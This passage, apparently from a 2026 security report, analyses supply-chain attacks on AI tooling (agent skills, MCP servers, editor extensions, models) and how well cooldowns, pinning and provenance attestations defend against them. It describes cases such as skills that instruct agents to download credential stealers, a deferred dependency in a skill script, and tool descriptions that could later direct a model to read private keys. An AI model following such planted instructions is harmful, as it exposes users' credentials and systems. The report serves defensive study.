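| paperclip-ai, July 2026 | PyPI | Under 1 hour to discovery (Zenity) |
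| browser-use-headless, July 2026 | PyPI | Under 2 hours to discovery (Zenity) |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes to quarantine (PyPI) |
| axios, March 2026 | npm | About 3 hours to discovery (Datadog) |
| Nx, August 2025 | npm | About 4 hours online (Datadog) |
| node-ipc, March 2022 | npm | 8 days to discovery (JFrog) |
| Paperclip skills, July 2026 | skills.sh | 22 days from malicious change to removal (Zenity) |

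Some of the difference between PyPI and skills.sh may come from the form of the attack rather than from how closely people watch each registry. The PyPI packages contained the credential-stealing program, which a scanner could recognise, while the skills contained only instructions to fetch it, in a secondary file.

Better communication could also have helped. The packages sent stolen data to the same web address as the program that the skills downloaded. Anyone who searched skills.sh for that domain on July 13 could have found the skills 19 days before Zenity did.

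A malicious package can also remain available after it is discovered. Zenity says that both PyPI projects recorded downloads until July 26, but doesn't explain why. If browser-use-headless was still available until then, a seven-day cooldown alone would have allowed users to install it from July 20. To block it, they would also have needed a tool that checks public malware records, which listed the package.

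### What a delay would have done

Skill registries have no standard cooldown, so the effect of one depends on when it starts. It could start when a skill first appears in the registry or when the skill's contents last changed. The table applies both rules to the Paperclip skills and shows on how many of the 22 dangerous days, from July 11 to August 2, a new user could still have installed the malicious version. The figures are in whole days because Zenity gives only dates for most events.

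| Delay | Clock starts at listing (July 5) | Clock restarts when the skill files change (July 11) | Clock also restarts when the surrounding project changes (July 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 1 day | 22 | 21 | 20 |
| 7 days | 21 | 15 | 12 |
| 30 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the delay is counted from listing, a one-day delay would have ended on July 6, five days before the skills became malicious, so it would have achieved nothing. A seven-day delay would have ended on July 12, the day after the change. The 30-day delay would have ended on August 4 and worked only by luck, because the skills had been removed two days earlier. An attacker who knew about the rule could list a clean skill, wait a month while people installed it, and then make it malicious.

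Restarting the clock takes away that option. A seven-day delay would have protected new users until July 18, and a 30-day delay until August 10. The last column includes a change on July 30, when the attacker added another way to trigger the malware during Paperclip's installation. If that change had also restarted the clock, a seven-day rule would have blocked new installs for the campaign's final three days. But a cooldown that falls back to the previous version, as package managers do, would have offered the malicious July 11 version, bringing the figure back to 15.

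Even if the waiting period restarted, a one-week wait would not have covered most of the dangerous period, because nobody raised the alarm for three weeks. On PyPI, both discoveries came well before a one-day delay would have ended.

### Examination and a restarting clock

Waiting protects users only if someone examines the release during the wait and the wait restarts with every change. Packages on npm and PyPI meet both conditions fairly well, because every new version has its own upload time and several companies scan new uploads. Local MCP servers distributed as packages benefit too, at least if the developer's cooldown covers the command that starts them.

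Skills do worse on both counts. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found version information on only one of the marketplaces it studied, ClawHub. A registry could fix this by computing a hash of each skill's folder and recording when that hash first appeared. It shouldn't rely on the dates in the author's Git history, because authors can set those themselves. It would also need to keep old versions. Some ClawHub publishers repeatedly release new versions without any real change, and without an older copy to install, their skills might never come out of the cooldown.

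Getting new tools examined is harder. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that ClawHub grew from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in 91 days, a net gain of about 350 a day. About 78% of the skills had no stars and no comments. This is only a rough sign of neglect, because people can star a skill without reading it or read it without leaving a trace. Of the skills whose text the researchers could analyse, 85% mentioned sensitive abilities worth checking, such as running commands or using credentials.

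*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* describes continuous monitoring of new skills by researchers. Its published scan covered all of ClawHub but only the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh. Waiting is likely to protect users more on a registry that outsiders scan in full.

Visual Studio Code extensions have numbered versions, and Microsoft scans them before release, so a cooldown that restarts with each version would be easy to build. But the existing two-hour delay is too short. Only three of the seven attacks in the table of detection times came to light within two hours, and by PyPI's account one of those three, LiteLLM, was still available for download at that point. A model file also has a fixed form that a registry can date, but it is unclear how many people examine new uploads or how quickly they find a malicious one. The operator of a remote MCP server can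 change the program without publishing a version, so a cooldown would have no release date to start from.

### The missing detection times

There is little good data on how long it takes to detect malicious AI tools. GitHub's malware advisories, which many tools use to warn developers, cover eight package ecosystems, according to GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*. Skills, editor extensions and models aren't among them. The Paperclip timeline is unusually complete, but it covers only one campaign, and a campaign that lasts three weeks is more likely to make news than one that a registry stops in an hour.

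To settle the question, registries would need to publish four timestamps for each malicious item: its first listing, the change that made it malicious, the first report and the removal. They should also publish daily install counts and say whether a victim, a scanner or a researcher found the problem. Anyone could then calculate the share of malicious installs that a given waiting period would have prevented. If most malicious skills disappeared within three days of turning malicious, a seven-day cooldown would make as much sense for skills as for packages. If three weeks is typical, a useful cooldown would need to last about a month, and developers who want a tool in its first week probably won't accept that.

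The calculation must also include attacks that stayed hidden for a long time. Researchers could save a copy of each registry every day and scan the old copies again a year later with better tools. An item that turned out to be malicious and was still online would count as undetected for the whole period. This depends on registries keeping their records open, but ClawHub's public file history and the text of its comments both became unavailable during Xiong and Zhang's study.

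## Can an AI tool be fixed to a reviewed version?

Waiting gives other people time to examine a release, and pinning then keeps that release in place. Pinning suits ordinary packages because the lock file records a hash of each package file. On every install after the first, the package manager hashes the file it receives and stops if the result differs from the recorded hash, so the developer doesn't have to trust the registry or the maintainer to send the same file again.

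A version number guarantees less because it is only a label. It is fairly reliable on npm and PyPI, which don't let publishers replace a released file. But PyPI has long let maintainers add files to an old release, such as a prebuilt copy for another kind of computer, and pip may choose the new file. An exact version also fixes only one package, so a developer who starts weather-mcp 1.2.0 with a one-line command still gets the newest permitted versions of the packages it depends on.

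Labels are least reliable in Git, which most projects use to store their code, because whoever controls a project can move a label such as "v6" to different code. After an attack in May 2026, the software project Nx replaced such labels in its build steps with hashes, according to *Postmortem* (Hsu, 2026).

A hash protects the user of an AI tool only if the tool arrives as a file and the file determines what the tool does.

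### Skills

Most skills are stored in Git, so a developer can pin one to a commit, a saved state of the project whose hash covers every file. The agent then gets the same instructions and scripts each time. A developer who pinned the Paperclip skills when they first appeared would not have received the malicious setup guide that the attacker added six days later.

Some projects already work this way. Vercel's command-line installer for skills writes a lock file, skills-lock.json. Flutter, Google's app-building toolkit, has rules for adding outside skills. These rules, *Third-Party Agent Skills*, require contributors to let the installer generate that file and forbid writing it by hand.

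A pinned skill can still download new code when it runs. In January 2026, the security company SafeDep demonstrated what it calls a deferred dependency attack. The example in SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* is a skill named helpful-formatter, which tells the agent to tidy code by running a short Python script. A comment at the top of the script lists one dependency, the package halo4, without a version. Each time the agent runs the script, the package manager uv downloads the newest halo4 from PyPI and runs it with the agent's permissions.

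A reviewer would find nothing malicious, because nothing malicious exists yet. The attacker can publish a harmful halo4 months later, and the skill will run it on its next use. The skill's commit hash will still match, because its own files haven't changed.

SafeDep recommends scanners against this attack, including one it makes, but its simplest recommendation is to give every dependency an exact version, which costs nothing. An attacker who wrote the skill won't do that, so the user has to. SafeDep notes that unpinned dependencies are an old problem in ordinary packages. But packages list their dependencies in a standard place, where a package manager can find and lock them, while a skill may mention a dependency anywhere in its prose or scripts.

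In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They downloaded 1,434,046 skills that the index SkillsMP listed on June 6, 2026, and built a tool that searches each skill's metadata, instructions and scripts for its dependencies, including packages, other skills and outside services such as MCP servers. On 500 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand, the tool found 98% of the dependencies, and 92% of those it reported were real.

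About 37% of the skills depended on at least one package, skill or service, but only 1.4% had a metadata field that could declare a dependency. A user who wants to pin everything therefore usually has to read the whole skill to find its dependencies. Only a fifth of the skills had a version number of their own.

Even that isn't enough when skills use other skills. The skill windows-95-web-designer declares no packages and names only three other skills. Those refer to further skills, and Jia and colleagues reached 1,754 packages by following the whole chain. This is the most extreme case in the study, but 22% of the skills with dependencies acquired packages only through other skills. An agent may not follow most of these references in a given task, so the totals describe what a skill could bring in, which may be far more than it normally does.

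Jia and colleagues found 3,413 skills that lead to the npm package axios, 98% of them only through their dependencies. In the cases they inspected by hand, installation instructions that named no version caused the exposure. For three hours in March 2026, the newest version of axios was malicious. An agent that followed such instructions during that time could have installed it, even if the skill the developer had chosen never mentioned axios.

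A lock file for skills also needs more than a name, because about 59% of the skills share their name with at least one other skill, and nearly all of these shared names belong to skills with different contents. Jia and colleagues recommend recording the exact version, source repository and folder path of everything a skill depends on. Many developers instead copy a skill's folder into their own project. The copy can't change without their knowledge, but they may lose the record of its source and version, so they won't know when the original author fixes a mistake.

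Skills that download instructions are the hardest to pin to a reviewed version. In an automated audit on skills.sh's page for *deep-explorer* (2026), Snyk warns that the skill has the agent copy another repository and install the skills in it. Whoever controls that repository can change the agent's instructions. The money-radar skill used a product list on its publisher's website in a similar way.

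Reputable skills also read live content. SafeDep offers a skill that answers questions about its products by reading the company's live documentation, and advises users to turn on automatic updates. A pinned copy of the documentation would go out of date, which would defeat the skill's purpose. Users therefore have to trust SafeDep's website for as long as they use the skill. That is reasonable for a security company's own manual, but much less reasonable for a stranger's list of investment products.

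Agents rarely give the user another chance to object. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration from December 2025 in which security researchers used a skill to run live ransomware. After the user had approved it once, the skill could download code and open network connections without asking again. A reviewer should therefore treat whatever a skill's web addresses and installation commands fetch as content the pin does not cover. Some of that content is easy to bring under the pin, for example by copying a web page into the skill's folder.

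### Extensions and automatic updates

An editor extension is easier to pin in principle, because each version is a single numbered file. But Visual Studio Code checks for new versions and installs them automatically unless the user turns this off, according to *Extension Marketplace* in the VS Code Docs.

On May 18, 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Nx Console, an editor extension with more than 2.2 million installs. They had stolen a contributor's GitHub credentials a week earlier, and at the time any core contributor could publish a release without a second person's approval. When the editor activated the extension, the malicious version searched the machine for passwords, cloud keys and publishing tokens.

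By Hsu's timeline, the release was on Microsoft's marketplace for about 18 minutes and on Open VSX for 36. Microsoft emails publishers about every upload, and a maintainer who wasn't expecting a release happened to read the email within minutes. Open VSX sends no such email, and nobody thought to check there until they had dealt with Microsoft's marketplace.

The number of victims is uncertain. Microsoft counted 28 installs, and Open VSX counted 41 downloads from 21 internet addresses. Nx recorded about 6,000 activations of the malicious version. One person can activate an extension several times, but 6,000 is still hard to reconcile with 28 installs. Hsu suggests that Microsoft's figure may leave out updates. If so, nearly everyone affected had installed a genuine version earlier and received the malicious one through an automatic update.

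GitHub may have been one of the victims of the Nx Console attack. Kurmi (2026) reports in *Nx Console VS Code Extension Compromised* that GitHub lost about 3,800 internal code repositories after a malicious extension infected an employee's computer. GitHub didn't name the extension, but Nx's chief executive said the company was working with GitHub and Microsoft on the effects of the attack.

Microsoft added its two-hour delay to automatic updates on June 3, about two weeks later. The delay would have been enough in this case, at least for people using Microsoft's own editor and marketplace, but only because a maintainer noticed a routine email.

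Users can get stronger protection by pinning extensions to a fixed version. According to bobbyhadz's *How to install an Older Version of an Extension in VS Code*, they can turn off automatic updates for all extensions, or choose an older version of a single extension, which VS Code then stops updating automatically. For companies, InfoQ's *VS Code 1.123 Adds Two-Hour Extension Update Delay* (2026) suggests a list of permitted versions or an internal marketplace that offers only approved extensions.

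Pinning an extension to a reviewed version fixes only the extension's own file. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-5161* (2026), the malicious version of Nx Console contained code that downloaded the main part of the malware from a remote repository when the developer opened a project. Legitimate extensions also download programs. JetBrains' *Update, disable, and uninstall* says that a new version of the ReSharper extension may download a new backend, the program that performs most of its functions, the next time the user opens a project. A reviewer who inspects only the extension's file would miss that program.

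### Models and the names that point to them

Among AI tools, downloaded models are the best suited to pinning. Hugging Face stores models in Git repositories, and the usual loading software lets a developer request a specific commit. If the developer doesn't specify a commit, the software downloads the publisher's current version. For a model in the safetensors format, the commit fixes all the weights, and nothing in that file can fetch anything else.

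Some models come with their own Python code, which may be in a different repository from the weights. The loading software then has a separate setting for the code's version, so a developer who pins only the weights could still run new code.

Pinning also protects against the reuse of abandoned names. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of its publisher's name and its own name. If a publisher deletes its account, somebody else may be able to register the publisher's name and upload a different model to the same address. Programs that use the address will then download the new model. Unit 42 demonstrated this attack in 2025 by registering abandoned names, uploading models under them, and getting Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms to run those models.

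A program set to load a specific commit would fail to load the replacement, because the new repository doesn't contain that commit. This failure is much safer than running a stranger's model, but the program still stops working, so anyone who depends on a model should keep their own copy.

Developers can't hash a hosted model, because the weights stay on the provider's computers and the developer's program sends requests to a named model. Providers commonly offer a general name, which they move to newer models over time, and a more specific name for a fixed version. Using the specific name is the closest developers can get to pinning the model, but they have to trust the provider to keep that version fixed. The provider can also change the safety filters or hidden instructions around the model without altering its weights. Sending the same test questions every week and comparing the answers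 would reveal a large change, but probably not one that affects only a few unusual requests.

Pinning a skill to a reviewed version also offers less protection when the model changes. A skill's effect depends on the model that reads it, so a skill that is harmless with one model may be harmful with the next. The new model might follow an ambiguous instruction that the old one ignored. A company that reviews a skill by running it should record which model it used and repeat the test when the model changes.

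### The postmark-mcp backdoor

A local MCP server from npm or PyPI is a package, so the developer can pin it like any other. The safest way is to install it in a project with a lock file and have the AI application start that copy.

Pinning an early version would have protected users of the best-known malicious server. In September 2025, someone published an npm package called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through the company Postmark. The uploader, who had no connection to Postmark, had copied the company's code from GitHub and published it under the same name on npm, where Postmark had not released a server. The first 15 versions worked properly, but version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the uploader's address.

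Pinning version 1.0.15 would have protected a developer from the backdoor in version 1.0.16, which anyone who fetched the newest version each time would have received. The uploader deleted the package from npm when Koi, which had discovered the backdoor, asked about it. But anyone who had already installed version 1.0.16 and pinned it would still have had the backdoor.

The Postmark-MCP package was harmless for only two days. The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025) dates the first upload to September 15, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version, 1.0.16, to September 17. These dates don't support Koi's account of trust built up over a long time and then betrayed, in which such a tool can be legitimate "for months". A one-week cooldown would have blocked every version during the harmless period.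 But OSV's public malware record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared on September 26, nine days after the malicious version, so a week's wait alone might not have been long enough.

Koi's estimate that about 300 organisations were using the package is also weak. Koi assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads represented active users, but the package had only 1,643 downloads in total. Eriksen reports that a new npm package gets 60 to 100 automated downloads. If each of the 16 versions got that many, automated downloads would account for 960 to 1,600 of the total.

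### How often MCP servers change

A developer who uses a remote server can pin only its name and web address. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) studied how stable the entries behind those names are. In August 2026, Kraishan collected every entry in the official MCP Registry, which covered 21,643 servers and 72,606 published versions. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, he compared each version with the next to find changes in the description, the listed packages and the remote addresses.

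Of the 8,900 servers, 51.1% had changed at least one of these. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, leaving the identifiers as they were. For 370 servers (4.2%), the remote address moved to a different host while the server kept its name. An application that saved the old address will keep using it, so the move affects new users and any application that looks the name up again.

The 40.6% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because about nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had a new description, which is only a registry summary of up to 100 characters. The registry doesn't record the tool definitions, which contain the model's instructions for using each tool. None of the 72,606 version records contains one, so a publisher could rewrite every tool definition without leaving a trace in the registry.

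Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found much more stability. The entries for about 75% of servers never changed. The two results differ mostly because they include different servers.

| | Kraishan | Bharti |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2025 to August 2026 | April 30 to July 28, 2026 |
| Method | Compared successive published versions | Compared 120 snapshots of the registry |
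| Servers included | 8,900 with more than one version | 18,748, including those with one version |
| Share that changed | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Kraishan's 4,547 changed servers are 21% of all 21,643 servers, which is close to Bharti's figure. A developer who picks a server at random is therefore more likely to get one with a stable entry than the 51.1% figure suggests.

Changes are also concentrated in a few servers. In Bharti's data, the 5% of servers that changed most accounted for 61% of all changes, and only about 12% of servers changed in any 30-day period. New servers changed the most. Among servers that Bharti could follow from their first week to their tenth, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days to 6.9. Reviews by developers who install a server in its first week are therefore the most likely to go out of date.

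Bharti runs mcpindex.ai, a commercial service that scans MCP servers, and recommends rechecking a server whenever its description changes and checking the whole registry regularly. That advice suits his business, but he discloses the connection and has released the data behind the main results. His finding that three-quarters of entries never change also gives little reason for constant scanning.

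Like Kraishan's, his data cover only servers' registry entries, not what the servers do, so the stable 75% may include servers whose tools have changed completely.

### Why a change is not proof of malice

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for weaknesses. Among the servers with several versions, those with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of at least one serious finding and 2.34 times the odds of any finding. Odds are the number of servers with a finding divided by the number without. If 7 in 100 servers without silent changes had a serious finding, an odds ratio of 2.96 would mean that about 18 in 100 servers with silent changes had one.

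These findings come from a program that searches for suspicious patterns, and many are false alarms. Kraishan checked 294 of them by hand and judged 165 (56%) to be real. The program was correct for 93% of the unpinned dependencies it reported, but only 17% of the places it flagged as letting an attacker inject commands. After correcting for these errors, he estimates that about 7.6% of servers have a serious weakness, compared with 11.1% in the raw results.

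The serious findings were mostly careless settings, such as a server that accepts connections from anyone. The scan found no hidden instructions to the model in any of the 14,353 servers, although it could have missed disguised ones. So the odds ratio of 2.96 links silent changes to poor security, not to malice. Kraishan suggests that both come from loosely run projects. Project size could be another cause, because large projects may publish more versions, and they also give the scanner more files in which to find a problem. In a separate calculation, the odds of a serious finding nearly doubled with each unit of the logarithm of the number of files. The odds ratio of 2.96 doesn't adjust for size.

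Popularity is of little use in distinguishing servers with serious findings from those without. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a server's GitHub stars was associated with 22% lower odds of a serious finding, after adjusting for size, age and a few other features. Together, stars and these other features explained very little of the difference between servers.

Most changes have ordinary explanations, such as a developer rewriting a clumsy description or moving to a cheaper hosting company. Kraishan expects that most of the 370 address changes were routine, but a takeover would look the same in the registry. He recommends treating a change of host as a major new release that requires the user's consent. Only 370 servers changed host in about a year, so users would rarely see the request.

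### Pinning the tool descriptions

An AI application can add some of the missing protection itself. Kraishan proposes that it record a server's host and package hashes when the user first approves the server, and warn the user if they later change. The same method works for tool descriptions, which the registry doesn't track. The application computes a hash of each tool's name, description and list of inputs, and recomputes it each time it requests the list of tools. If a tool has changed, the application withholds it from the model until the user has seen the old and new text side by side.

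This would stop a server that offers a harmless weather tool at first and later adds an instruction to read the user's private keys. It would not protect users if the description was malicious from the start. It also depends on users reading the warnings, and they will stop reading them if there are too many. Nobody has measured how often live tool descriptions change. If they changed as often as registry entries do in Bharti's study, a developer with ten servers would see roughly one of them change each month, which seems manageable.

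The larger limit of pinning a tool's description is that the tool's behaviour can change while the description stays the same. The postmark-mcp backdoor needed no change to the description, because the tool still sent email as promised. With a local server, checking the package's hash would at least have shown that the program had changed. The operator of a remote server can make the same change without altering anything the user can see, and signing the tool definitions wouldn't help, since they would still be accurate. Pinning the description also doesn't cover the tool's answers, which the model reads too.

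Anyone who needs a fixed version of a remote server must run it themselves, which is possible only if the operator publishes the code. Otherwise they are trusting the operator, much as with any online service, and should decide what data to send on that basis.

### Do pins preserve old flaws?

Pinning a tool to a reviewed version keeps out later fixes as well as later attacks. *An AI skill for skeptical dependency management* (2026) notes that AI coding assistants sometimes pin packages to versions from two years ago, so developers may also have old pins they didn't choose.

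On May 11, 2026, a contributor to Nx installed packages in an outside project that had a seven-day cooldown. One of the packages was malicious and 77 minutes old, so the cooldown should have blocked it. But the project had pinned the package manager pnpm to version 10.14, which was too old to support cooldowns. That version ignored the setting without a warning and installed the malware, which stole the contributor's GitHub credentials. The theft led to the Nx Console attack. Hsu now advises teams to add an automatic check that stops the build if pnpm is older than version 10.16.

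This is a weak argument against using pins, though it is a good reason to keep track of them. For packages, the update tools and vulnerability scanners that developers combine with cooldowns can already tell them when to change a pin.

AI tools have less of this support. Extensions have some, since OSV now has a record for the malicious Nx Console, but it appeared two weeks after the attack. GitHub's malware advisories don't cover skills, and copies of a skill can remain available after a warning about the original. Jia and colleagues found that copies of clawhub1 remained in a GitHub repository, where other skills could depend on them, after security researchers had publicly reported the skill as malicious. Users can't pin a remote server to a version, but its operator can fix a flaw for everyone at once.

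Developers who pin skills therefore have to look for fixes and warnings themselves. Every few weeks, they can compare their copy with the publisher's current version, read the differences and search for reports about the skill and its publisher. This takes little time for a page of instructions, but a skill that depends on hundreds of packages, directly or indirectly, needs a tool that can check the whole dependency chain.

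## What does proof of origin establish?

Pinning keeps a developer on a version that somebody has reviewed, but it doesn't verify that the first version they install, or the next update, comes from the project named on the package. Trusted publishing and provenance attestations are meant to verify this. npm has supported trusted publishing since July 2025, and attackers have since published malware through it.

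### From a build to a signed record

For the imaginary weather-mcp package, publishing and checking a release would take five steps.

1. The maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow file may publish weather-mcp.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, which states the repository and workflow it belongs to.
3. npm compares the token with the maintainer's settings. If they match, it issues a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
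4. The workflow also uses its identity to get a short-lived signing certificate from Sigstore. It then signs an attestation that ties the package's hash to the repository, the workflow and the builder, which is the service that ran the build.
5. The user's software checks the signature and the hash, then compares the repository, workflow and builder with the ones the user expects.

Users can easily skip the final comparison. A valid signature alone shows only that some workflow built the file. SLSA therefore recommends that users require a particular builder rather than accept any valid attestation. If LiteLLM's genuine releases had carried attestations, this check would have exposed the malicious releases of March 2026, which attackers uploaded with a stolen token.

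Since September 2026, an npm package can have several publishing configurations, each with its own repository and workflow, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Maintainers who released test versions through a second workflow previously needed workarounds or a long-lived token, so the change removes a reason to keep such tokens. But each extra workflow is another one that attackers could compromise, and users who check which workflow published a package now have to accept more than one.

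### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages without stealing an npm token or changing the release workflow. Tanner Linsley's *Postmortem: TanStack npm supply-chain compromise* (2026) reconstructs how the attacker did it.

The attack began with a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone can submit to a public project. One of TanStack's workflows measured how each pull request affected the size of the project's packages. The workflow used a GitHub trigger called pull_request_target, which runs workflows in the project's own security context without waiting for a maintainer to approve a first-time contributor. The workflow had to build the proposed code to measure it, so it ran the attacker's program.

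That program couldn't publish anything, but it planted malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that the project's workflows share to save time. The attacker then emptied the proposal and closed it about 40 minutes after opening it.

Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the poisoned cache, and the attacker's code searched the build machine's memory for the identity token used in trusted publishing. The code then used the token to publish directly to npm, even though the workflow skipped its own publishing step because the project's tests had failed. A second accepted fix started another run, which published a second malicious version of each package about six minutes after the first.

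An outside researcher reported the attack about half an hour after the first release. Linsley thinks TanStack was lucky, because an attacker who hadn't broken the tests could have published unnoticed for hours longer.

The malware stole credentials from machines that installed it, looked up other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malicious code. SLSA counts more than 170 further packages, including some from Mistral, a French company that makes AI models. NewMaxx (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, lists Mistral's packages on both npm and PyPI, as well as guardrails-ai, a PyPI package that checks model output. A developer could therefore have received the malware through an AI tool without using TanStack.

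All the malicious TanStack versions had valid attestations with the correct repository, workflow and branch. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail*, the US government's record of the compromise, also states that the releases went through TanStack's own trusted-publishing arrangement. The attestations correctly recorded where the build ran, but the attacker's code had been running there too.

### Would a higher SLSA level have stopped it?

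The security company Strobes concluded that no provenance checker could distinguish the malicious releases from TanStack's real ones. The SLSA project agrees, but disputes reports that the packages had reached its Build Level 3. npm's own provenance meets only Level 2.

At Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and authenticates the record of it. An outsider can't forge a record from a repository they don't control. However, anyone who can influence the build can still corrupt it, so the user has to trust every developer with that ability.

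Level 3 adds isolation. One build must not be able to plant files in a cache that another build uses, read the platform's signing secrets or affect the environment of a later build. The TanStack attack did all three. SLSA argues that a platform meeting Level 3 would have blocked the poisoned cache and so prevented the attack.

The argument holds for the route this attacker took, but isolation wouldn't keep out malicious code that a project brings into its own release build, such as through a compromised dependency. The platform would then build the malicious package as instructed and issue an accurate attestation for it. SLSA acknowledges this limit and notes that developers who want Level 3 on GitHub currently have to use a shared workflow that somebody else maintains. They then depend on whoever controls that workflow.

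SLSA describes two other checks that could have caught the attack. The project could have set an alert for any package published during a failed build, and it would have gone off within minutes. Independent rebuilders could also have compiled the same source code on their own machines. If a build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives the same file, a poisoned package would differ from the rebuilt one.

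GitHub has since blocked parts of this attack route. In June 2026, it changed its standard tool for fetching code so that the most common unsafe uses of pull_request_target fail, but GitHub (2026) warns that a workflow can still fetch and run a stranger's code with other commands. In July, it announced limits on how less trusted workflows can modify shared caches. GitHub also said it would block pull_request_target by default in public repositories from December 2, 2026, which would protect projects whose maintainers don't know about the problem.

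Linsley's most important criticism is that once a project has set up trusted publishing, nobody reviews individual releases, and any code that runs in the workflow can get a token to publish. npm's optional staged publishing adds that review. Since September, maintainers can approve a staged version only after npm has finished scanning it for malware.

A similar case followed TanStack. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* that the security company CloudSEK linked a September campaign to another compromised npm package with valid provenance.

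### LiteLLM's second takeover

LiteLLM says that after the March attack it introduced a new release pipeline with isolated environments and stronger security gates. The Korean article *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) reports that the project also moved its releases into a separate repository. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on October 21, 2026, the official pipeline built and signed version 1.107.0, which stole credentials and installed a back door.

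*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May 27, when someone at LiteLLM mistakenly put a file containing the master key to an internal system in a public repository. Staff soon noticed and removed the file, but nobody revoked the key. On October 10, the attacker used it to enter the system, which ran AI agents that proposed code changes. The agents used a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker copied it and gained full control of every repository.

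The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens and tried to make the release repository fetch its package from a malicious repository. The change needed an approval that the attacker couldn't get, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions. Normally, an engineer had to start a release and a special account, locked to a device in LiteLLM's office, had to approve it. That week the company had relaxed the rule so that one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

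PyPI offered the malicious version of LiteLLM for about an hour and three quarters. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials could access.

An attestation from this pipeline would presumably have listed LiteLLM's real release repository and workflow, because the build ran there. That information would have been accurate, but it wouldn't have helped someone decide whether to install the package. Level 3 wouldn't have helped either, because the attacker had gained the right to change what the release build did and didn't need to cross into it from another build.

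SLSA's newer Source Track is a better fit because it records how a code change entered a repository, including whether branch protection was active and whether the change met the review rules. If LiteLLM had published such records and users had required them, users' software could have rejected a release made after someone bypassed the review. But users would have needed records for the release repository, which the attacker changed, as well as for LiteLLM's main code.

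The new pipeline may have been useful despite the October attack. In March, one stolen PyPI token was enough to publish a release. In October, the attacker collected every secret available to the project's automated builds but still published through the pipeline, perhaps because there was no PyPI token left to steal. LiteLLM's weakest point had moved to its GitHub accounts. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the two-person rule even if the company had not relaxed it. A final approval held outside GitHub would be harder to remove, which is another reason to approve releases at the registry.

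### When a repository name changes hands

Exploiting the flaw that Bloom Security found in npm's trusted publishing required no stolen credentials. Zorz (2026) explains in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that npm identified the permitted repository by name. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, someone else could sometimes register the old name. They could then add a workflow file with the right filename and receive permission to publish the package.

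GitHub also gives each repository and owner a permanent number and includes both numbers in the identity token, but npm didn't check them. Bloom tested the whole attack on its own package and repositories, and the resulting release carried a valid attestation for the new repository.

Bloom's attestation was also true, but the name in it now belonged to a different repository. A user who compared that name with the one on earlier releases would have seen no change. Only software that compared the permanent numbers could have detected the switch.

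More than 1,500 packages were exposed, with over a million combined downloads a month. They averaged fewer than 700 each, so most were minor. GitHub protects some of the more active projects by retiring their names when the owner renames or deletes an account. Golan Myers, a researcher at Bloom, says it is unknown whether attackers used the flaw.

GitHub already knew that names were unsafe for this purpose when Bloom reported the npm flaw in June 2026. In April, GitHub (2026) had announced that it would add the permanent numbers to the identities that workflows present to cloud providers, because otherwise someone who took over an old name might gain access to the previous owner's cloud resources. GitHub announced a fix for the npm flaw on October 2.

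A publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it, and the first successful release binds it to the permanent identity. It is unclear whether GitHub did the same for configurations that maintainers had used before the change. Maintainers who have renamed or moved a repository should delete the old configuration and create a new one.

### An accurate record of a look-alike

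Attackers who publish a look-alike don't need any of these techniques. They can register weather-mpc on npm, create a GitHub repository with a similar name and publish through their own workflow. npm will accept the release, and it will have a valid attestation that correctly names the attacker's repository as the source.

According to SLSA, Level 2 provenance protects well against impostor packages because an attacker can't produce an attestation from the genuine source. This protection works only if the user already knows the genuine source. A company that has written down the correct repository for an internal package can reject an impostor automatically, but a developer who heard about an MCP server that morning has probably taken the repository's address from the same search result or blog post as the package name.

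In the Paperclip campaign, an attestation would have accurately listed the attacker's copy of the project. The postmark-mcp case was even harder, because no genuine npm package existed whose attestation a user could have compared with the impostor's.

Proof of origin is weakest when a tool is new, because a first release has no earlier releases to compare it with. Someone still has to find the right repository, for example by following a link from the company's own website, and record it for later checks.

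### What a signature on a model covers

OpenSSF's model-signing project applies the same methods to AI models. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file in the model, lists the hashes and signs the list. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and detect a change.

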